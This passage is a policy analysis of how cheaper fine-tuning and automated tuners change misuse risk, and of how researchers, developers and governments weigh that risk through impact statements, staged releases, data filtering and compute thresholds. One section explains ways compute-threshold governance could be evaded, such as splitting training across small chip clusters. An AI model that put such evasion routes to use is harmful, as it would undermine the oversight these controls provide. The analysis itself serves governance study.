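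Serious intrusions have depended more on skill, because an attacker has to find a way in, understand an unfamiliar network and recover when something goes wrong. General improvements in models have reduced the skill required. So have free programs that organise a model's work on an attack, which Anthropic says reproduce much of what a suspected state group used in 2025. OpenAI's failure to make gpt-oss better at hacking through special tuning suggests that such tuning contributes less than either. That could change now that the underlying models are stronger, since a small gain matters more when a model can almost complete an attack. People with some skill are the most likely to benefit. The beginners in the Talos records struggled to build on what they had made, and an automated tuner would help them only if they could define and test what they wanted.

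Materials, laboratory work and data remain obstacles to making biological weapons. Wallace and colleagues noted that assembling some of their data took more expertise than a novice would probably have. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help more people build specialised biological models, though a lack of data and physical access may still hold those people back.

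No major AI-enabled terrorist attack is on record, so these risks can't be estimated from past cases. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats such an attack as credible, whether biological, chemical or digital, but has to rely on hypothetical scenarios to describe it. Because the models keep improving, the lack of attacks so far is weak evidence of safety.

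Cheaper tuning has had its clearest effect on the making of fake nude images. The main obstacle used to be skill with image software. A fine-tuned model removes that obstacle, and the user doesn't need materials or access to anyone's network. Thousands of people can use a model that one person has tuned. Even cheaper tuning would probably add little for those users, who already have free tools that run on a phone. The greater danger is that tuning becomes this easy for some other harm that a model can carry out from start to finish.

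## How researchers, developers and governments weigh the risk

Researchers rarely need permission to publish a tuning method, so they are usually the first to weigh its risk. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist with every paper, including a question about the good and bad effects the work might have on society. The conference asks them to consider deliberate misuse and harm that could follow when people use the method as intended.

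The guidelines give foundational research more leeway. Researchers need to point out a harmful use only if their work leads directly to it. For example, those who improve the quality of generative models can reasonably mention that people might use them to make deepfakes for disinformation, but those who develop a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks don't need to mention that it could help people train deepfake models faster.

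### What authors write about misuse

Most automated tuners are generic in this sense. JoBS, the fine-tuning optimiser from Chen and colleagues, receives only a numerical score after each trial and has no access to the test itself, so it works the same way for school mathematics as for anything else its user can score. The paper's impact statement mentions only benefits, but elsewhere Chen and colleagues suggest that the score could be the time people spend on a chatbot. A tuner that maximised this might well produce a chatbot that people find hard to leave. That harm would come from using the tuner as intended, and NeurIPS asks authors to consider harms of this kind.

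Raina and colleagues address harm in one sentence, saying they know of none from AMD's cluster-planning system beyond the harms of large-scale training in general. They also expect the system to help small research groups, which could plan a training run by simulation and rent a cluster only to check the best few layouts.

Other authors acknowledge the risk and then discount it. Wang and colleagues rely on the underlying models to become safer. They also say that their tool gives non-experts results that used to require specialised teams. If both statements are right, the models' safeguards will have to hold against many more people who can get the most out of a prompt, whether through their own skill or with software.

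Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025), in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, taught models with one to eight billion parameters to repair faulty Python code by issuing short editing commands and checking whether the program then worked. Their impact statement lists the risks of misuse, misinformation, job losses, concentrated power and an AI takeover. They attribute most of these risks to frontier models and conclude that their own work adds little, except perhaps by spreading capabilities to bad actors. They hope that wider access for everyone else will offset this.

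The researchers' results support the conclusion that the work adds little. With the training, the smallest model repaired 7.8% of the programs at the first attempt, up from 1.3%, but the largest did worse than without it. The researchers measured neither the benefits of wider access nor the harm, so their results don't show whether the benefits offset the harm.

Chen, Yang and Wu (2026) warn in *One Algorithm, Two Goals* that more efficient fine-tuning may also make harmful adaptation easier. Their method, DualSFT, scores all the training examples and all the model's weights, then fine-tunes only the most useful 5% of the weights on the most useful 10% of the examples. For a model with three billion parameters, this takes 7.4 GPU-hours, or about $22 at $3 an hour. They recommend a misuse assessment before anyone deploys the results in a sensitive field. A responsible hospital or bank might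 follow this advice, but the code is public, so someone planning harm could use the method without an assessment.

All five teams present easier access as a benefit, and the worry about misuse is that the same access also helps people who would do harm. How much a team writes about harm seems to have little to do with how much its method could improve a model. JoBS gives a person with one GPU a noticeably better specialised model, but its paper contains no warning. The longest discussion of harm accompanies a method that made an eight-billion-parameter model worse.

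### Small contributions and their sum

There is a good case for the leeway that NeurIPS gives. A new optimiser usually replaces an older one that is free and nearly as good. If it were withheld, someone else would probably publish something similar within months. If every optimiser paper had to warn about deepfakes, weapons and fraud, readers would soon skip the warnings, including the few that mattered.

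The weakness is that small savings compound. Suppose ten papers each cut the cost of training by 10%. Each team can truthfully write that its method changes little. If the savings are independent, together they reduce the cost to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of what it was. The real saving would be smaller because improvements overlap. With the overlap that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the cost would fall by about half.

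No single author is responsible for that sum or could prevent it by withholding a paper, and it also includes what defenders gain. So it makes little sense to ask each author whether the whole trend is dangerous. Conferences, funders and governments can judge this better because they see many papers at once. They could learn more by asking how much each method saves compared with the best free alternative, and for whom, than by asking about harm in general. The five impact statements don't give this information, although most of the papers contain the measurements needed to work out at least part of it.

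### What developers hold back

Companies have more to withhold than academics do. In 2023, OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for keeping GPT-4's recipe secret, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. Secrecy makes rivals spend time and compute on finding their own recipe, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the work. Secrecy protects very little if the company publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads the model gets the benefit of the tuning without the recipe.

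A company can also release a model in stages. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest and watching for misuse between releases. It reported no strong evidence of misuse before it released the largest. Anthropic has taken a similar approach more recently by gradually widening access to Mythos. It can also withdraw that access, which OpenAI could not do once it had published GPT-2's weights.

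Moonshot took a third approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The change doubled the model's failure rate but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

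The effect was probably small because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Removing data may work better for knowledge that is separate from other skills, such as the steps for making a particular toxin. Even then, a user could supply the missing documents in a prompt or connect the model to a search tool.

Fine-tuning could also restore what Moonshot removed. When OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking, special training hardly helped, but that model hadn't had this kind of material filtered out in the same way, so there may have been less to regain. The value of Kimi's filtering depends largely on how much it would cost to recover the missing 9.5 points. If an automated tuner could do it in a day on rented chips, the filtering wouldn't stop anyone who tried to undo it.

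### Compute thresholds in law

Governments can't inspect every tuning method, so the EU and California regulate according to training compute. Developers can estimate this compute before a run begins, and only a few companies can afford very large amounts of it.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers of models above that threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish their plans for managing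 catastrophic risks. Neither law bans training a model above its threshold.

Efficiency gains weaken these rules because training a model to a given level of capability takes less compute each year. For example, Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well as GPT-5, but Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

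Better tuning can have the same effect. Suppose a developer needs 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a given level of performance. A tuner that makes training 1.7 times as efficient reduces this to 8.8 × 10²⁴. The model is just as capable, but the EU's presumption no longer applies to it.

Lawmakers anticipated some of this. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it because of the model's abilities or number of users. California requires a state agency to review its definitions every year. But regulators who keep lowering a threshold to cover the same capability will eventually have to supervise many small developers.

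Most fine-tuning of someone else's model doesn't make a company the provider of a new one under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. They suggest treating it as one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, so a third would be about 2.4 × 10²³. The entire JoBS search on that model took around 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about ten thousand times less than that threshold. Prompt optimisation doesn't train the model, so it adds no training compute.

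### When thresholds would stop working

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, considers a much stricter use of thresholds. He asks what could prevent governments from halting AI development if they later decided they had to. He starts from a proposed international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of compute. Countries would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models that weren't catastrophically dangerous.

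The agreement concentrates on training because it is easier to police than running a model. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, a government can't prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves copies on many machines.

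A ban of this kind works only while a dangerous model needs more compute than the threshold allows and nobody can gather that much compute outside the monitored centres. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. He gives no date for when this would defeat the ban, but says control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

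Suppose a model with some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The table gives rough estimates of how long it would take for smaller amounts of compute to produce the same capability, at different constant rates of efficiency improvement. The estimates are based on an H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and a consumer GPU performing 10¹⁴.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold | 10²³ FLOP, a year's work for eight H100s | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a year's work for one consumer GPU |
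|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 9.5 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 3 years | 4.5 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |

These times are probably too short for someone training a model alone, because the fastest estimates seem to include help from larger models and some of the biggest gains may depend on large training runs. A consumer GPU might also have too little memory for the model.

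Compute thresholds could fail in other ways. Developers might learn to train one model across many small groups of chips, each within the permitted size. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for traffic between the groups, though skilled developers might hide it. A model trained below the threshold might also become dangerous when given more computing time to reason.

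Barnett thinks that a halt lasting more than a few months would require restrictions on research, aimed narrowly at work that improves general capabilities. A generic optimiser, which the NeurIPS guidelines treat as the least worrying kind of paper, is closer to that target than a tool for one specialised task. Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, so as fine-tuning improves, more existing models could meet that definition.

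Research restrictions would be hard to enforce. Barnett suggests keeping track of the relatively few people who can advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly, but these researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. AI systems that do research would also make such interviews much less useful. Experiments with tuning agents suggest that this is already a problem for routine improvements, though not yet for new ideas.

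Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He would have governments track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor chips, require companies to report their models' capabilities, and begin talks between the United States and China. He considers the present burden small, but it would be larger for some people. He suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would instead rent computing from large data centres and so lose the independence that attracts many users to local models. His argument is also weakened by relying on a deadline nobody can see, since people could make the same argument equally well at any date. It is more persuasive for steps that impose little burden and that governments can later reverse, such as reporting rules, than for limits on research.

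### American policy on open weights

The United States has so far chosen to watch open-weight models without banning them. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study these models, and one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The agency compared the risks of open weights with those of closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions but didn't rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act.

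That advice is now mainly of historical interest. The NTIA was judging the models of early 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open models, which is consistent with the government's later decision not to ban them. The government still tests some open-weight models, including Chinese ones, so part of the NTIA's approach remains in place.

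Congress may go further by creating a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each of which would set up such a regulator in the Commerce Department. None had become law as of 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
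| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models cause unintentionally, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Requiring approval before release would matter most for open weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards. All three proposals are about frontier models, so they probably wouldn't cover a university that published a tuning method. One of them, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, could still affect tuning research inside the companies it covered.

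### Preparing for the spread

Toner and Bernardi's team expect capabilities to spread anyway, so they think the useful decision is how to use the time before that happens. Their approach requires governments to learn about a dangerous capability early, but it doesn't require anyone to suppress a tuning paper. Barnett's reporting rules would also give governments that early warning, though he wants the information for a different reason.

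There is barely enough time to fix software flaws before open-weight models catch up. The best open-weight model lags by 93 days in general ability, so if a company takes the usual 90 days to fix a flaw, every user would have three days to install the repair. The measured lag in cybersecurity is four to seven months, which leaves users about one to four months. A developer can give defenders more time by sharing a new model with them before its public release, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

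Preparing for biological attacks takes years, so it has to begin before a dangerous model exists. Governments could require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, and could pay for disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment. These measures help whether an attacker uses a tuned model, an untuned one or a textbook, so governments can start on them without first settling how much tuning adds to the risk.

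Extra time to prepare helps little where defence stays harder than attack no matter how long people have. For example, a person shown in a fake nude image has no way to block it, however much notice they get. In such cases, laws against the specific use, and the action against websites that Kapoor and colleagues recommended, do more than extra time.

### What these decisions have in common

Authors, companies and governments use different procedures, but much of their reasoning depends on the same five considerations.

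NeurIPS expects a warning only when the work is closely tied to harm. Biden's executive order on AI used the same idea. It required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Marginal risk is the risk a tool adds beyond that of the alternatives people could use instead. The NTIA makes this kind of comparison between open-weight models and closed ones. By the same reasoning, one more optimiser seems harmless when several good ones are already free.

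The risk also depends on who benefits from the savings. Almost anyone can use a saving on a single GPU, though it changes few decisions, and only groups that have a thousand GPUs can use a saving at that scale.

The balance between attack and defence varies by field and can change over time. A tool that finds software flaws favours defenders if they get it first and can fix them quickly, but it may favour attackers a few months later.

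How much evidence a decision requires should depend partly on whether it can be undone. Barnett classes algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, the spread of chips as difficult to reverse, and a country's refusal of inspections as reversible. A company that wrongly delays a release can still publish later, but it can't undo a release that turns out to be a mistake. Delay can also harm people if the work would have protected them.

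A generic method is less tied to any particular harm than a specialised one, but it contributes more to the general progress that makes compute thresholds less effective. Someone worried about fraud or bioterrorism would therefore scrutinise specialised tools most closely, while someone worried about losing control of frontier AI would focus on general ones.

### Three cases

A generic optimiser such as JoBS is the easiest case to judge because it has no connection to a particular harm, free substitutes perform almost as well, and most of the people it helps have ordinary aims. Publication is irreversible, but withholding the method would deny attackers very little. Its developers can still reduce the risk with little effort, for example by building a safety test into the default score. The combined effect of many such methods remains a concern, but that is a matter for research policy rather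 than one team's impact statement.

A recipe for faster training on large clusters raises a different concern, because it helps companies, well-funded laboratories and states, including any state that has obtained chips in secret. The system from Raina and colleagues has predicted training speed on 1,024 GPUs to within 5%. Renting that many GPUs at $3 an hour each costs about $2.2 million a month, so a fraudster or a small terrorist group gains nothing from the system.

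Such a recipe also affects regulation differently from other kinds of tuning. A better layout makes the chips work faster but doesn't change the number of operations a model needs, so it weakens a limit on cluster size but not a threshold in FLOP. AMD's system found a 27% gain in speed for one model, and with that gain 100 chips do the work of 127. Part of the gain may have come from less precise arithmetic, because the tuned run used 8-bit numbers and the published one 16-bit. A government that worries about secret training would achieve more by tracking the chips than by suppressing the recipe, because the recipe is useless without them. Publication therefore seems reasonable, but officials who set limits on cluster size should allow for recipes like this one.

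A tuner built for a hazardous domain calls for much more caution. One example would be a program that tunes a model to design more harmful biological agents and includes training data and an automatic test of the results. Its search algorithm may be no better than JoBS, but the data and the test are dangerous because they contain expertise that a user would otherwise have to supply. An attacker could have few substitutes for them, and defenders might need years to prepare. So few people have a legitimate use for such a program that someone could vet each of them.

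In that case the authors could publish the general algorithm and demonstrate it on a harmless task. They could share the data, the test and the tuned settings only with vetted researchers, or not create them at all. Compute thresholds would not help, since the fine-tuning might take less than a day on one GPU. Even the lower limit for biological models in Biden's order would have been thousands of times too high to cover it.

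Many tools fall between these cases. The Cisco prompt tuner that sorts software flaws by type is a security tool but is of little use to an attacker. A tuner that rewarded a model for writing working exploits would be much closer to the biological example, although defenders could use it to decide which flaws to repair first. Its authors could follow a practice from security research and give defenders access for a fixed period before publishing. For now, this is largely up to them. NeurIPS reviewers can refer a worrying paper for a separate ethics review, but by then it is often already online.
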